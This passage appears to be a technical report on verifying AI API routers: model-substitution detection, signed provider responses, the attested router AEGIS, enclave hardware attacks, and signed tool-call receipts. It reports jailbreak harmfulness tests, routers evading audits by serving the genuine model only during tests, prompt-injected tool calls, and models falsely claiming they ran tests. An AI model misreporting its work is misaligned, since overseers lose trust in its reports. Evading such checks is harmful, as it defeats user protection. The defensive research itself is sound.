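Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 shadow APIs they had found. They chose popular services with a wide range of models and call them A, E and H. Each service offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which gave 24 combinations of service and model.

One test used LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that asks a model a set of chosen questions, measures how far its answers are from those of known models, and names the nearest one. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the nearest model was not the one the service claimed to sell. In another three, the nearest model matched the claim but the distance was unusually large.

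Some of the 11 look like fraud. The model labeled GPT-5 at services A and E matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and the one labeled GPT-4o-mini at service H matched the even smaller Qwen2.5-7B. But the model labeled GPT-5-mini at service H matched GPT-5, which is more expensive, so an operator would lose money on that swap. In that case, the program may have failed to distinguish two closely related models.

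The GPT-5 result is also puzzling. Services A and E scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues note that a model that small should have done much worse. Either the fingerprint is wrong or the services sent different requests to different models.

To measure LLMmap's error rates, the researchers set up six services of their own, three honest and three with a substituted model. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At the 3% rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest cases on average, so chance errors probably don't explain all 11 flagged cases. However, the trial covered only three pairs of models.

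The largest performance gaps appeared where the fingerprint was correct. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams. The three services averaged about 37%, and the largest gap was 47.21 points. On a legal test, the gaps were 40 to 43 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or turned off to save money. If so, a log that named Gemini 2.5 Flash would be correct but misleading.

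Safety results also differed. Zhang and colleagues used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Under one jailbreak, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the three services scored about 0.67. A researcher using these services would have underestimated the risk from the official model.

Zhang and colleagues describe three pricing patterns among the mismatches:

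- Service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its answers matched Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- Service A charged the official price for GPT-5, and its answers matched GLM-4-9B.
- Service H charged 9% above the official price for GPT-4o-mini, and its answers matched Qwen2.5-7B.

Across the 24 cases, price did not predict how far accuracy fell. However, Wu and colleagues later flagged unusual answers at seven of ten routers that charged less than the official price and at two of ten that charged the same or more. With only 20 routers, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

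### How an equality test works

Zhang and colleagues also used Model Equality Testing, which compares a service's answers with those of a reference model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that the method's developers audited services offering Llama, Meta's family of open models, and found deviations at a third of them.

The method is a *two-sample hypothesis test*. Let *P* be the distribution of answers from the official service and *Q* the distribution from the router. The null hypothesis, which the auditor keeps unless the evidence against it is strong, is

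H₀: *P* = *Q*.

The auditor sends the same prompts to both services, collects *m* answers from one and *n* from the other, and calculates a number *T* that is larger the more the two sets differ. To find out how much difference would arise by chance, the auditor pools all the answers, then repeatedly divides them at random into groups of *m* and *n* and recalculates *T*. The p-value is the share of these random divisions in which *T* is at least as large as the original. If it is below a chosen threshold, usually 0.05, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

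The test can reject an honest service, which should happen about 5% of the time with a threshold of 0.05. It can also pass a dishonest one, which becomes less likely as the auditor collects more answers or the models differ more. In the trial with known models, which used 600 requests per service, Zhang and colleagues measured rates of 4.67% for false alarms and 18.67% for missed substitutions.

On the real services, the test rejected equality in 40 of 66 comparisons. If all three services had been faithful, about three rejections would be normal.

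Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro at service A scored 40 points below the official version on the AIME problems, yet its fingerprint matched and the equality test on the same problems found no significant difference.

A rejection doesn't prove fraud either, because honest companies can run the same model in different ways. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a composite null hypothesis, which covers a range of legitimate ways to serve the model instead of one exact distribution. The test stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest services tested. After a few hundred requests, which cost only cents, it detected a service that replaced 10% of responses.

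### Occasional substitution and single altered responses

Rare substitution is much harder to detect. Suppose the official model answers 99% of the test questions correctly and a cheap substitute answers 40%. If the router uses the substitute for a share *f* of requests, the router's score falls by 59*f* percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at a significance threshold of 0.05, the auditor needs roughly 170 answers from each service if *f* is 10%, and nearly 6,000 if it is 1%.

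Detection also depends on how similar the two models are. Wu and colleagues mixed answers from official models and cheaper ones in known proportions, then measured how often their test detected the substitution. When Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied 10% of the answers in place of Claude Opus 5, the test flagged 94.1% of the mixtures. When GPT-6 Luna supplied 25% of the answers in place of the larger GPT-6 Astra, the test flagged only 4.0%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had picked questions that the cheaper models tended to get wrong.

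These calculations assume that the router treats test requests like any others. If it detects a test, it can use the genuine model until the test ends. To make detection harder, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses queries designed to avoid recognisable patterns. However, the auditor must run a genuine copy of the model on their own computer, which is impossible for closed models such as Claude.

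A result can also go out of date. Wu and colleagues retested 35 pairs of router and model after 11 to 18 days, and seven gained or lost a flag. They did not retest the official services against themselves, so they can't say how many of these changes were due to chance.

These methods compare large sets of answers, so none of them can verify a single log entry. A router can use the right model every time, change one package name in one tool call, and still pass. Even a router that alters many responses may go undetected. Luo and colleagues ran an equality test on responses with altered tool calls whose wording still came from the genuine model, and the test detected a difference in 54.2% of runs.

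### How a provider signature works

To prove what a model said in one response, the provider can sign that response. Luo and colleagues built a system for this called sign-c. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes an extension to existing model APIs, and Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, proposes an internet standard modelled on the signatures that protect email from forgery. The details differ, but the procedure is broadly the same:

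1. The client sends its request with a fresh random number and keeps a copy of both.
2. The provider puts the response into a standard byte form. This is necessary because two messages can have the same meaning but different spacing or a different order of fields, and their hashes would then differ.
3. The provider combines a hash of this form with a hash of the request and the client's number, and signs the result with its private key.
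4. The client receives the response and the signature. It rebuilds the signed data from the request it sent and the response it received, then checks the signature with the provider's public key.
5. The client runs the tool call only if everything matches.

Sign-c uses session and turn numbers in place of the random number. It signs

*b* = (*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))),

where *s* is the session, *t* the turn, *q* the request, *c* the part of the response that the client executes, κ the conversion to standard form and *H* a hash function. For a response, κ keeps only the tool calls, in order, and the reason the response ended. A router can therefore change spacing without breaking the signature, but not a command.

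The client must get the provider's public key from a source other than the router, which could substitute its own. In Luo and colleagues' design, the client fetches the key directly from the provider's website or has it built into its software. The client must also know in advance that this provider signs every response. Otherwise the router could remove the signature and the response would look like one from a provider that doesn't sign.

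In the build repair, these checks would have the following results.

| What happens | What the client's check shows |
|---|---|
| The router replaces lodash with another package, or adds a second command | The response does not match the signature |
| The router changes the build errors before the provider receives them | The request does not match |
| The router delivers a signed response from the day before | The fresh number, or the session and turn, does not match |
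| The router removes the signature | The signature is missing, which counts as a failure |
| The router uses a cheaper model from the same provider | The signature is valid but names the cheaper model, if the design includes the name |
| The router changes only the sentence explaining the command | Nothing in sign-c; a mismatch if the signature covers the whole response |
| The model itself chooses a harmful package | Nothing, because the response is genuine |
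| A compromised client runs a different command | Nothing, because the change comes after the check |

Flores explains that substitution becomes difficult because a router that secretly uses a cheaper model can't forge the expensive model's signature. The client rejects a response with no signature, and passing on the cheaper model's genuine signature would reveal the switch. Sign-c leaves the model's name out of the signed response and relies on the key to reveal a switch, so a provider that used one key for all its models might need an additional check.

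Luo and colleagues tested sign-c on new-api, the open-source router software that many resellers use. In one set of tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and accepted all 694 unaltered ones. The cryptography added about 3 milliseconds to responses that typically took 18 seconds. The researchers ran their own signing program alongside the router, so the trial tested the method realistically but did not test a provider's service.

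If the client keeps the request and the signed response, anyone with the public key, such as an overseer, can later use the same signature to check that neither the client nor the router invented the tool call. A provider could then no longer blame the router for a bad package that its own model chose.

Old signatures stay useful only if the provider's key stays secret. Flores distinguishes a retired key from one that someone may have stolen. Signatures made before a normal retirement remain valid. After a theft, an auditor must reject every signature made with that key, including old ones, because a thief can put any date on a forgery.

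### Streaming and format conversion

Providers usually send a response in small pieces as the model produces it, and some clients act on the early pieces before the rest arrive. The provider can't sign the complete response until the model finishes it, so these clients would act before they could verify the signature.

Guan's solution is a chain of hashes. The chain starts with a value *h*₀ that depends on the request, and each new piece *C*ᵢ updates it:

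*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *H*(*i*, *C*ᵢ)).

The provider signs the final value. If a router changes, removes or reorders a piece, every later value changes, so the final signature fails verification. The provider can also sign intermediate values, so a client can verify the first part of a response before the rest arrives. In Guan's prototype, which used a simulated provider, verification took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds.

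Flores uses one signature at the start of a response and another at the end. The first covers the provider, the model's name and the request, so the client can refuse the wrong model before showing any text. The second covers the content. If the second signature never arrives, the client reports an incomplete response, because a dropped connection looks the same as some attacks.

The content signature covers only the kinds of data that the provider lists for its stream format. If a provider forgot to list tool calls, it would sign the text but leave the tool calls unprotected.

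A client can still show text as it arrives, as long as it waits for a valid signature before running any tool. This adds a short delay for clients that would otherwise start the first of several tool calls early.

Format conversion is a harder problem. A router that offers many models through one interface may translate a Claude response into OpenAI's format. This changes the bytes even if the meaning stays the same, so a signature on the exact bytes fails even though the router is honest. Developers who see repeated false alarms may turn the check off.

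Luo and colleagues reduce this risk by signing only the tool calls and the reason for stopping, which both formats contain. They found no false rejections when the router changed spacing or field order, but they did not test conversion between providers' formats or the reassembly of streamed pieces. Routers routinely do both, so this is an important gap in the evidence.

Guan instead allows a trusted router to sign a statement that it converted one response into another. The client can see who made the change, but not the original response. The signed statement also doesn't prove that the conversion was correct. A dishonest router on the client's trusted list could replace lodash during the conversion and sign the result. The signature would not stop the installation, but it would identify the router afterwards if the provider had kept the original response.

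The request has a similar problem, because routers may add their own instructions to it for legitimate reasons. Flores requires the client to report such a change but not to refuse the response. Guan lets the client choose which parts of the request must stay the same. If the extra tokens that Wu and colleagues found at five routers were added text, a strict check would have rejected responses from all five.

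### Exposed secrets and genuine but harmful responses

Signed responses do not stop a router from copying secrets. Luo and colleagues offer an optional layer that encrypts the content and leaves only routing information readable. This also needs the provider's cooperation, because the provider's side must be able to decrypt the content. Xie and colleagues avoid that requirement with an attested router, which proves to the client which code it runs.

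A valid signature also doesn't show that a command is safe, since the provider would sign a tool call caused by prompt injection like any other. Skipping permission prompts because a response was signed would make a client less safe.

The provider can also run a cheaper model and sign the expensive model's name, and the signature will be valid. Flores says that his design can't detect this, but it does give the customer lasting evidence of what the provider claimed, which could matter in a dispute if other evidence of the substitution appeared. That evidence is weaker if the provider uses one name for several versions of a model, because the signature then proves only that it claimed to have used one of them. Flores therefore recommends a separate name for each fixed set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

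### What providers offer

In March 2026, Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* reported that OpenAI did not sign its API responses. Anthropic signed the blocks that contain a model's extended reasoning, but not the model's text or tool calls.

Anthropic's signatures, unlike those described above, let Anthropic check that nobody has altered the earlier reasoning blocks a client sends back during a conversation with tools. The client can't make the same check because it has no public key. Even if it had one, a router could leave the reasoning untouched and change the tool call after it, because the signature doesn't cover the call. A reasoning signature in a log therefore doesn't prove to an overseer what command the model produced.

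Liu and colleagues proposed signed responses as the remedy for altered tool calls. Crosley notes that Liu's team found no major provider offering them as of April 2026, and *Router-Side Injection* (2026) reported the same in late July. Wu and colleagues, whose study appeared in November, still had to judge routers by comparing their answers and bills with the official ones.

Some smaller projects do sign responses. *llm sign*, a published software library, checks signed responses in OpenAI's format against the provider's web certificate. The certificate links the signature to a web address, so the client doesn't need a new system for distributing keys. *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026), a technical proposal from June, includes signed tool calls and says they are already in production use. Neither shows that a client of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can verify a tool call.

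The llm sign library also has a mode that lets clients accept both signed and unsigned providers. This makes it easier to introduce signatures gradually, but if the client treats an unsigned response as normal, a router can avoid the check by removing the signature. Under Flores's proposal, providers would publish whether they sign every response, in a signed register and in the public records of their web domain, so that clients know when a missing signature is suspicious.

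### Obstacles to adoption

The cryptography is a smaller obstacle than engineering and standardisation, which Guan considers to be the remaining work. Sign-c uses a standard signature method, and Luo and colleagues estimate that a provider needs only one pair of keys and one signature per response. Developers still need agreed ways to find keys, shared test cases in several programming languages, and independent programs that reach the same verdict on the same response.

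The published designs disagree on basic choices.

| | sign-c | AEX | AIRP seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider signs | Tool calls and the reason for stopping | The whole response in a standard form | The exact content and the model's name |
| If the request changed on the way | The provider's side rejects it | The client decides which changes matter | The client reports it but may continue |
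| If the router converts the format | Not tested between providers | A trusted router signs the conversion | The signature on a complete, unstreamed response fails |

The first row reflects a trade-off. Signing less of a response lets honest routers reformat it but leaves more for a dishonest router to change. For example, sign-c's signature doesn't cover the explanation of a command, which a developer may rely on when deciding whether to approve the command.

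No standards body has settled these questions. Flores's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's standards. An earlier version, *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (2026), is labeled "Individual Submission", meaning no working group has adopted it.

Providers also have limited reason to act first. A signature mainly helps people who use a router, and some routers resell access against the provider's rules. It also gives customers permanent evidence against the provider if the model produces something harmful. But it would protect a provider from blame for commands its model never produced, and it could benefit customers of large, legitimate gateways. Xie and colleagues conclude that clients and router operators cannot count on providers to add such a system.

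Luo and colleagues designed sign-c to work for one provider and one client at a time, so a provider could adopt it without waiting for the others. A small program beside the client checks the signature. They suggest that providers eventually send the signature in an extra header of each response. Clients that don't recognise the header would ignore it, so existing software would keep working.

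## Routers that prove which code they run

Signed responses require the provider's cooperation, and no major provider has offered them. Without the provider's help, a router operator can run the router's message-handling code in special hardware. The hardware keeps the operator from reading or changing the messages and lets each client check which program is running. In June 2026, Xie and colleagues published AEGIS, a router of this kind. Unlike a signature on the response, AEGIS also protects the secrets in a request.

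### Enclaves, measurement and attestation

The administrator of an ordinary computer can read and change the memory of any program on it. An *enclave* is a hardware-isolated area for running code, and neither the machine's operator nor its operating system can read or change what is inside. Cloud companies sell this technology as *confidential computing*.

Isolation alone doesn't help a client, because the operator could have loaded a program that copies every message. The platform therefore calculates a *measurement*, a hash of the program image loaded into the enclave. Changing one line of the program changes the measurement. The hardware produces an *attestation*, a signed statement containing the measurement. The signature traces back to the company behind the platform, such as Intel, AMD or Amazon. The client checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

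A dishonest operator might replay a genuine attestation while running a different program. To prevent this, the client sends a fresh random number, which the enclave must include in the signed attestation. The enclave also includes a hash of the certificate it uses for the encrypted connection. If the client's connection uses the same certificate, the encryption should end inside the enclave and not in the operator's ordinary software.

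The link between an attestation and its connection may be weaker than it looks. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that none of seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection prevented an attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server but ends up encrypting its data for a malicious one. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Xie and colleagues checked their own protocol with an automated tool and found that the attestation stayed tied to the connection, but their model assumes that no key leaks from a genuine enclave running the approved code. The attacks divert the client to a compromised machine, so this assumption may explain the different results.

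An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is harmless. Similarly, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that when a company issues a certificate to a running program after checking its attestation, the certificate proves that a trusted process is on the connection but doesn't guarantee what that process will do next. Someone therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the attested measurement. Confirming this requires a *reproducible build*, in which anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets an identical image.

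### How AEGIS works

AEGIS splits a router into two parts. Logins, billing, the choice of provider account and the administrator's web pages stay in ordinary software on the operator's machine, called the *host*. The enclave contains only a list of permitted destinations and the code that handles the router's end of the client's encrypted connection and relays messages. On the client's side, a small program called a *sidecar* runs next to the agent. The agent sends requests to the sidecar as if it were the router.

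1. **The operator publishes the code.** The operator builds the enclave image and signs a document that lists the source code, the build instructions and the measurement. The operator then adds this document to a transparency log, an append-only public record.
2. **The client audits the code and pins the measurement.** The user, or a coding agent working for the user, reviews the source. The client checks the operator's signature and the log entry, rebuilds the image and compares the measurements. If they match, the client stores the measurement and accepts no other.
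3. **The sidecar verifies the enclave.** At the start of each session, the sidecar sends a fresh number and receives an attestation. It checks the hardware's signature, the measurement, the number and the certificate, and makes sure that the enclave is not in debugging mode. If any check fails, the sidecar sends nothing.
4. **The host chooses a route.** The sidecar sends the request to the enclave, which passes only the customer's router credential and some labels, such as the model's name, to the host. The host replies with a provider account's key and the name of a destination. The enclave looks up that name in its own list, so the host can't supply an address.
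5. **The enclave relays the messages.** It replaces the customer's credential with the provider account's key, sends the body of the request unchanged and returns the response unchanged. It reports only token counts, status and timing to the host.

In the build repair, the host would handle the command to install lodash only in encrypted form. It could block the response but could not replace the package name.

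Checking before sending is important because a client can't take back a secret it has sent. Checking first also suits streamed responses, because each piece arrives over the protected connection and the client can run an early tool call without waiting for a signature at the end. If the connection breaks before the end-of-response marker arrives, the client treats the response as incomplete.

A change to the relay code produces a new measurement, which clients must check before they accept it. Changes to billing or account selection don't affect the measurement, because that software is outside the enclave. To avoid rebuilding every version, a client can accept a new measurement signed with a key it already trusts, but then it depends on the key's owner to review the code.

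### The faithful-relay guarantee

Xie and colleagues define exactly what "unchanged" means. Let *b* be the request body that the client submits and *b′* the body that the provider receives. Let *r* be the provider's response and *r′* the response that the client accepts. The router is a faithful relay if, for any attacker with realistic computing power who controls the host,

Pr(*b′* ≠ *b* or *r′* ≠ *r*) ≤ negl(λ).

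Here λ is the security parameter, which roughly corresponds to the length of the cryptographic keys. The function negl(λ) is *negligible*, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/λ^*k* for every fixed *k*, so the attacker has practically no chance of getting an altered message accepted. The definition does not prevent the host from making a request fail.

The proof shows that the probability is no greater than the sum of three others:

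Pr(*b′* ≠ *b* or *r′* ≠ *r*) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

The term ε₁ is the attacker's chance of making the enclave run its program incorrectly. The term ε₂ is the chance of breaking the encrypted connection between client and enclave, and ε₃ is the chance of breaking the one between enclave and provider. All three are negligible if the hardware and the encryption work as intended.

The result depends on several assumptions:

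- The program in the enclave really does copy messages byte for byte. The proof takes this as given. The researchers support it with tests on awkward inputs, including images, tool calls and very large messages, all of which came through unchanged.
- The hardware isolates the enclave and signs only true attestations. The researchers exclude physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through things such as timing or patterns of memory access.
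- The organisations that issue web certificates don't issue a false one for the provider's address. The enclave accepts any valid certificate for that address. Requiring one specific key would be stricter, but requests would fail whenever the provider changed its key, until the operator published a new image.
- The provider and the model are honest.

A separate proof connects the running program to the source code the client reviewed. The proof assumes that nobody can forge an attestation or the operator's signature, or find two different images with the same hash.

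### What the tests measured

Xie and colleagues built a prototype of AEGIS on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave service. They ran the four kinds of attack defined by Liu and colleagues against an ordinary router, where all four succeeded, and then against AEGIS, which blocked them all. This result differs from a client-side filter's detection rate because AEGIS prevents the host from reading messages instead of trying to recognise malicious changes. A router therefore gains no advantage by tampering only in selected sessions.

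The researchers also tried to misuse the connections between the host and the enclave. The enclave refused a request when the host named an unknown destination, and it did not follow a reply that redirected the request to an attacker's machine. They also recorded the traffic on the host during a live response and found neither the prompt nor the answer in readable form.

The trusted relay is 851 lines of code in five files. This count leaves out the enclave toolkit, the base image and the build tools, which an auditor must also trust. Xie and colleagues argue that many projects share these components, so the community needs to audit them only once.

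To measure speed, the researchers replaced the provider with a local program that answered immediately. They also ran the same relay as an ordinary program, without an enclave.

| Measurement | Median added time |
|---|---|
| Small request through AEGIS | 5.7 ms |
| Small request through the same relay without an enclave | 3.7 ms |
| 1 MB request through AEGIS | 52 ms |
| 4 MB request through AEGIS | 183 ms |

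For a small request, the enclave and sidecar therefore account for 2.0 ms of the delay. Opening each verified session takes another 12 ms. With real providers, a short request took around a second, so users would hardly notice the extra delay. Coding agents send larger requests as a session goes on. At about four bytes per token, a conversation of 200,000 tokens would be roughly 0.8 MB, so the delay would be close to the figure for 1 MB.

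AEGIS also worked with real services. The researchers sent 100 requests through each of the OpenAI, OpenRouter and Google Gemini interfaces, and all 300 succeeded. In another test with up to 16 requests at a time, all 600 succeeded.

### Coding agents as auditors

Few users would read a router's source code, so Xie and colleagues tested whether a coding agent could do it for them. They planted ten separate faults in a minimal version of the code, each breaking a rule the relay must follow. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Neither reported a fault in the clean version.

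Codex missed two faults. One would have let the host replace the model named in the request with a cheaper one. The other was a mismatch between a destination's address and its path.

Ten faults are too few to establish how reliable such an audit is. An agent that catches only 74% of faults of this kind would still catch all ten about once in 20 trials. The researchers also chose the faults themselves. A dishonest operator would have more time to disguise a fault, and could test it against the same coding agents before publishing the code. Xie and colleagues treat the result as a sign that agents can review a small relay, not as proof that an audit finds every fault.

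An agent that audits a router should not reach its model through that router, because the router could rewrite the verdict. A user without direct access to a model provider could run an open model locally or ask someone else to do the audit.

Publishing the measurement in a public log partly protects users who never audit anything. An operator who wants clients to accept a malicious image must list it where others can examine it. If someone later finds the fault, the operator's signature shows who released that version.

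### Attested gateways and attested models

OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala already offer routers that run in enclaves. Xie and colleagues compare AEGIS with all three and examine OpenGradient's open-source code most closely. OpenGradient runs a full router in the enclave, including the code that chooses a provider and handles payments. By the same counting method, its gateway has 10,434 lines of code and AEGIS has 1,236. (The figure of 851 comes from a narrower count.) More code takes longer to review and changes more often, though the line count doesn't measure how many faults either program has.

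These gateways may also change the content, for example by converting it between providers' formats. The attestation then proves that the conversion program ran, but not that the provider received the client's exact request or that the client received the provider's exact response. An auditor would also have to review the conversion code. AEGIS avoids this by not converting anything, so the agent client must already use the format of the provider it calls.

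The client checks these gateways only after it has sent its request. If the check fails, the client can discard the response and refuse to run the tool call, but the gateway may already have read the prompt and any passwords in it.

OpenGradient's gateway supports more providers and makes it harder to link requests to a user's network address. It also signs a hash of each response, which gives the client a receipt. An overseer who took no part in the session can later use this receipt to check a stored response.

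AEGIS doesn't provide such evidence. It protects the live connection, but afterwards the client's log contains only an ordinary response. The client knows the response came through the verified relay, but an overseer who doesn't trust the client can't confirm this, because a compromised client could invent a tool call and claim it arrived through AEGIS. Xie and colleagues suggest that operators who want later checks could add receipts that include the client's fresh number.

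*Attested model serving* puts the model itself in the protected environment, and the client verifies the serving software before sending a prompt. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Tinfoil and Edgeless Systems' Privatemode work this way.

| | AEGIS | Attested gateway | Attested model serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the enclave | Small relay | Full router | Whole serving system |
| When the client checks it | Before sending | After sending | Before sending |
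| What it does with the content | Passes it on unchanged | May convert it | Runs the model on it |
| Choice of models | Providers on a fixed list | More providers than AEGIS | Only models the service hosts |

Unlike AEGIS, attested serving protects prompts from the company that runs the model. It can also prove which model answered if the measurement covers the model's weights. But a developer who needs a particular closed model can use attested serving only if a service with the right to run that model offers it. AEGIS works with existing providers because they can treat its enclave like any other customer.

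### What the host can still observe and choose

The host can't read the messages, but it learns their size and timing, the account and provider, and the number of tokens. The confidentiality guarantee doesn't cover anything the host can infer from these details. It can infer a lot when a provider streams its response, because the sizes of the encrypted pieces indicate the lengths of the tokens. Xie and colleagues cite a 2024 study that reconstructed parts of AI assistants' answers from such lengths.

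A router operator is better placed to do this than an outside eavesdropper, since all the traffic passes through the operator's machine. The enclave could add padding to hide the sizes, and the operator couldn't turn it off without changing the measurement. The prototype doesn't add padding, so it protects against altered commands better than it protects private text.

The host also chooses which provider account and which permitted destination to use for each request. It can't change the model named in the request, so it can't order a cheaper one from the provider. The client receives the provider's token counts unchanged and can compare them with its bill. But attestation doesn't show where the operator got the accounts, so a reseller could run AEGIS honestly on accounts paid for with stolen credit cards.

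One of the prototype's three destinations, OpenRouter, is also a router. If the host selects it, the enclave sends it the readable request, and the guarantee doesn't cover what OpenRouter does next. The client can still see every permitted destination in the audited code, so it can tell in advance whether a router sends requests straight to the model's provider. Xie and colleagues propose that an enclave could require the next router to prove its code too, but they have not built this.

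AEGIS would also deliver a false response from a dishonest provider, or a harmful call caused by prompt injection. It does not protect the user's own machine either. The agent finds the sidecar through an address in its settings, so an attacker who changed that address, as Forever Security did in its test of Claude Code, could bypass the check.

### Physical attacks on enclave hardware

The assumption about hardware has proved the weakest. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke the protections of the main enclave technologies for servers with Intel processors (SGX and TDX) and AMD processors (SEV-SNP). Several of the attacks required brief physical access to the server to insert a small device between the processor and the memory.

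One of these, Battering RAM, worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek, its developers thought rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians or the police might carry out such attacks, or someone might tamper with memory modules before delivery. They also expected a more advanced device could attack newer DDR5 memory.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) reported a successful attack, first disclosed in October 2025, on DDR5 servers. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for this kind of attack. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that the attestation system rated as fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign an attestation for any program, even one running outside an enclave.

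They also passed the attestation check for Nvidia's protected graphics processors, which many companies use to run AI models, by using an attestation from a different computer. The work itself ran without any protection. The demonstration broke the guarantees of dstack, Phala's software for running applications in enclaves. Phala also runs one of the attested gateways that Xie and colleagues compared. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

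*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device, built from $159 worth of parts, that makes a server read old data as if it were current. On Intel TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, and it then passed attestation. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that two of the results, reading another customer's memory and switching a protected machine into debugging mode, worked only in TDX's default mode. Forging the measurement also worked in the stricter mode, so choosing that mode would not protect a client that relies on attestation from this attack.

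A forged measurement would defeat a router like AEGIS. The sidecar would find the right measurement, a fresh number and a valid signature, so the client's log would record a successful check and the sidecar would send the request. The operator's own program could then read the request and do everything an ordinary malicious router can.

### Attacks that use only software

Other attacks don't require physical access to the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The chip derives its attestation key from this secret.

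*Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP by the software that manages a server's virtual machines. A cloud operator controls this software and could use the attack to read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL*, a paper for a 2027 security conference, describes how privileged software can recover data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors. An attacker could use this method to steal secrets from a router, even if they could not change its messages.

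These attacks matter more for a rented server than the physical ones because a malicious operator or an intruder could carry them out remotely. But manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update.

### How the manufacturers responded

Intel and AMD do not promise protection against most physical attacks. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research did not change this position. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. It gave the same answer to an earlier physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

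AMD made an exception in December 2025, when it released updates for an attack that required physical access (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*), although it still considered the attack out of scope. It also fixes some software flaws, such as the one in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which could let an administrator interfere with protected machines. But for side channels like those in a study of Intel's TDX, AMD's *TDXRay* notice calls the techniques known and out of scope, and refers software developers to existing good practice.

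The manufacturers' position is reasonable if a trustworthy company guards the servers. Chuang and colleagues object that many services use enclaves so that customers don't have to trust whoever runs the machines. Routers can have the same problem. An anonymous reseller who owns an Intel server can open it at any time, yet the attestation is supposed to protect customers from that reseller.

Some services have responded by checking where a processor is. According to Chuang and colleagues, users can require evidence that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre, or accept only specific processors known to be in safe places. Both checks are stronger than accepting any valid attestation, but the client must then trust the data centre's staff and whoever confirms the location.

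None of these papers reports an attack on Nitro Enclaves, which the AEGIS prototype runs on. A router operator who rents a Nitro server doesn't normally have physical access to it, because Amazon keeps the machine in its own data centre. The client must trust Amazon to guard the hardware and sign only true attestations, but this is a large improvement over relying on an anonymous reseller.

An overseer who wants to rely on attestations later should store them with the processor type and firmware version. When researchers publish a new attack, the overseer can find the sessions that used the affected hardware. The overseer can't tell from a stored attestation whether anyone exploited the flaw, because a forgery made with a stolen key also has a valid signature.

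## Signed receipts for tool calls

An attested router such as AEGIS protects messages in transit, but the client's log contains only ordinary text that an outsider can't verify. A *receipt* is a signed record of a single tool call that an overseer can check later. Formats differ, but a full receipt usually contains the fields below, shown with values from the build repair.

| Field | Content for the lodash installation |
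|---|---|
| Tool | The MCP server's command tool |
| Hash of the input | Computed from the arguments, including `npm install lodash` |
| Hash of the output | Computed from the text that npm returned |
| Time | When the signer made the record |
| Status | Success, error or refusal |
| Signer | An identifier for the signing key |

The hashes keep receipts small and keep commands and private data out of them. An overseer who has the client's log can hash the logged command and compare the result with the receipt. Without the log, the receipt shows only that some command ran. But a hash doesn't fully hide a predictable input. Someone who obtains the receipt could hash installation commands for popular packages until one matches. The format can prevent this by encrypting the hash or mixing in a secret random value.

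A signer can invent a whole record and then sign it, so a valid signature is weak evidence in the signer's favour, though it is strong evidence against the signer. How much an overseer can conclude from a receipt therefore depends mainly on who holds the signing key.

### Receipts from the agent's runtime

A model may tell its user that it ran the tests when it never did, or that a search found five emails when it found three. To catch such errors, *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses receipts signed by the runtime, the part of the agent client that executes tool calls.

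In Basu's system, NabaOS, the runtime executes each tool call and creates a receipt containing the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the time, the number of results and a few key facts, such as an email's sender. It protects the receipt with an HMAC, using a secret key that the model never receives. The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. In its answer, the model must label each claim as direct tool output, an inference or another kind of evidence, and cite the receipt behind it. A checking program then compares the claims with the receipts. If the model in the build repair reported a second build that never ran, the program would find no matching receipt.

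Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 1,200 contained a planted error and 600 contained none.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
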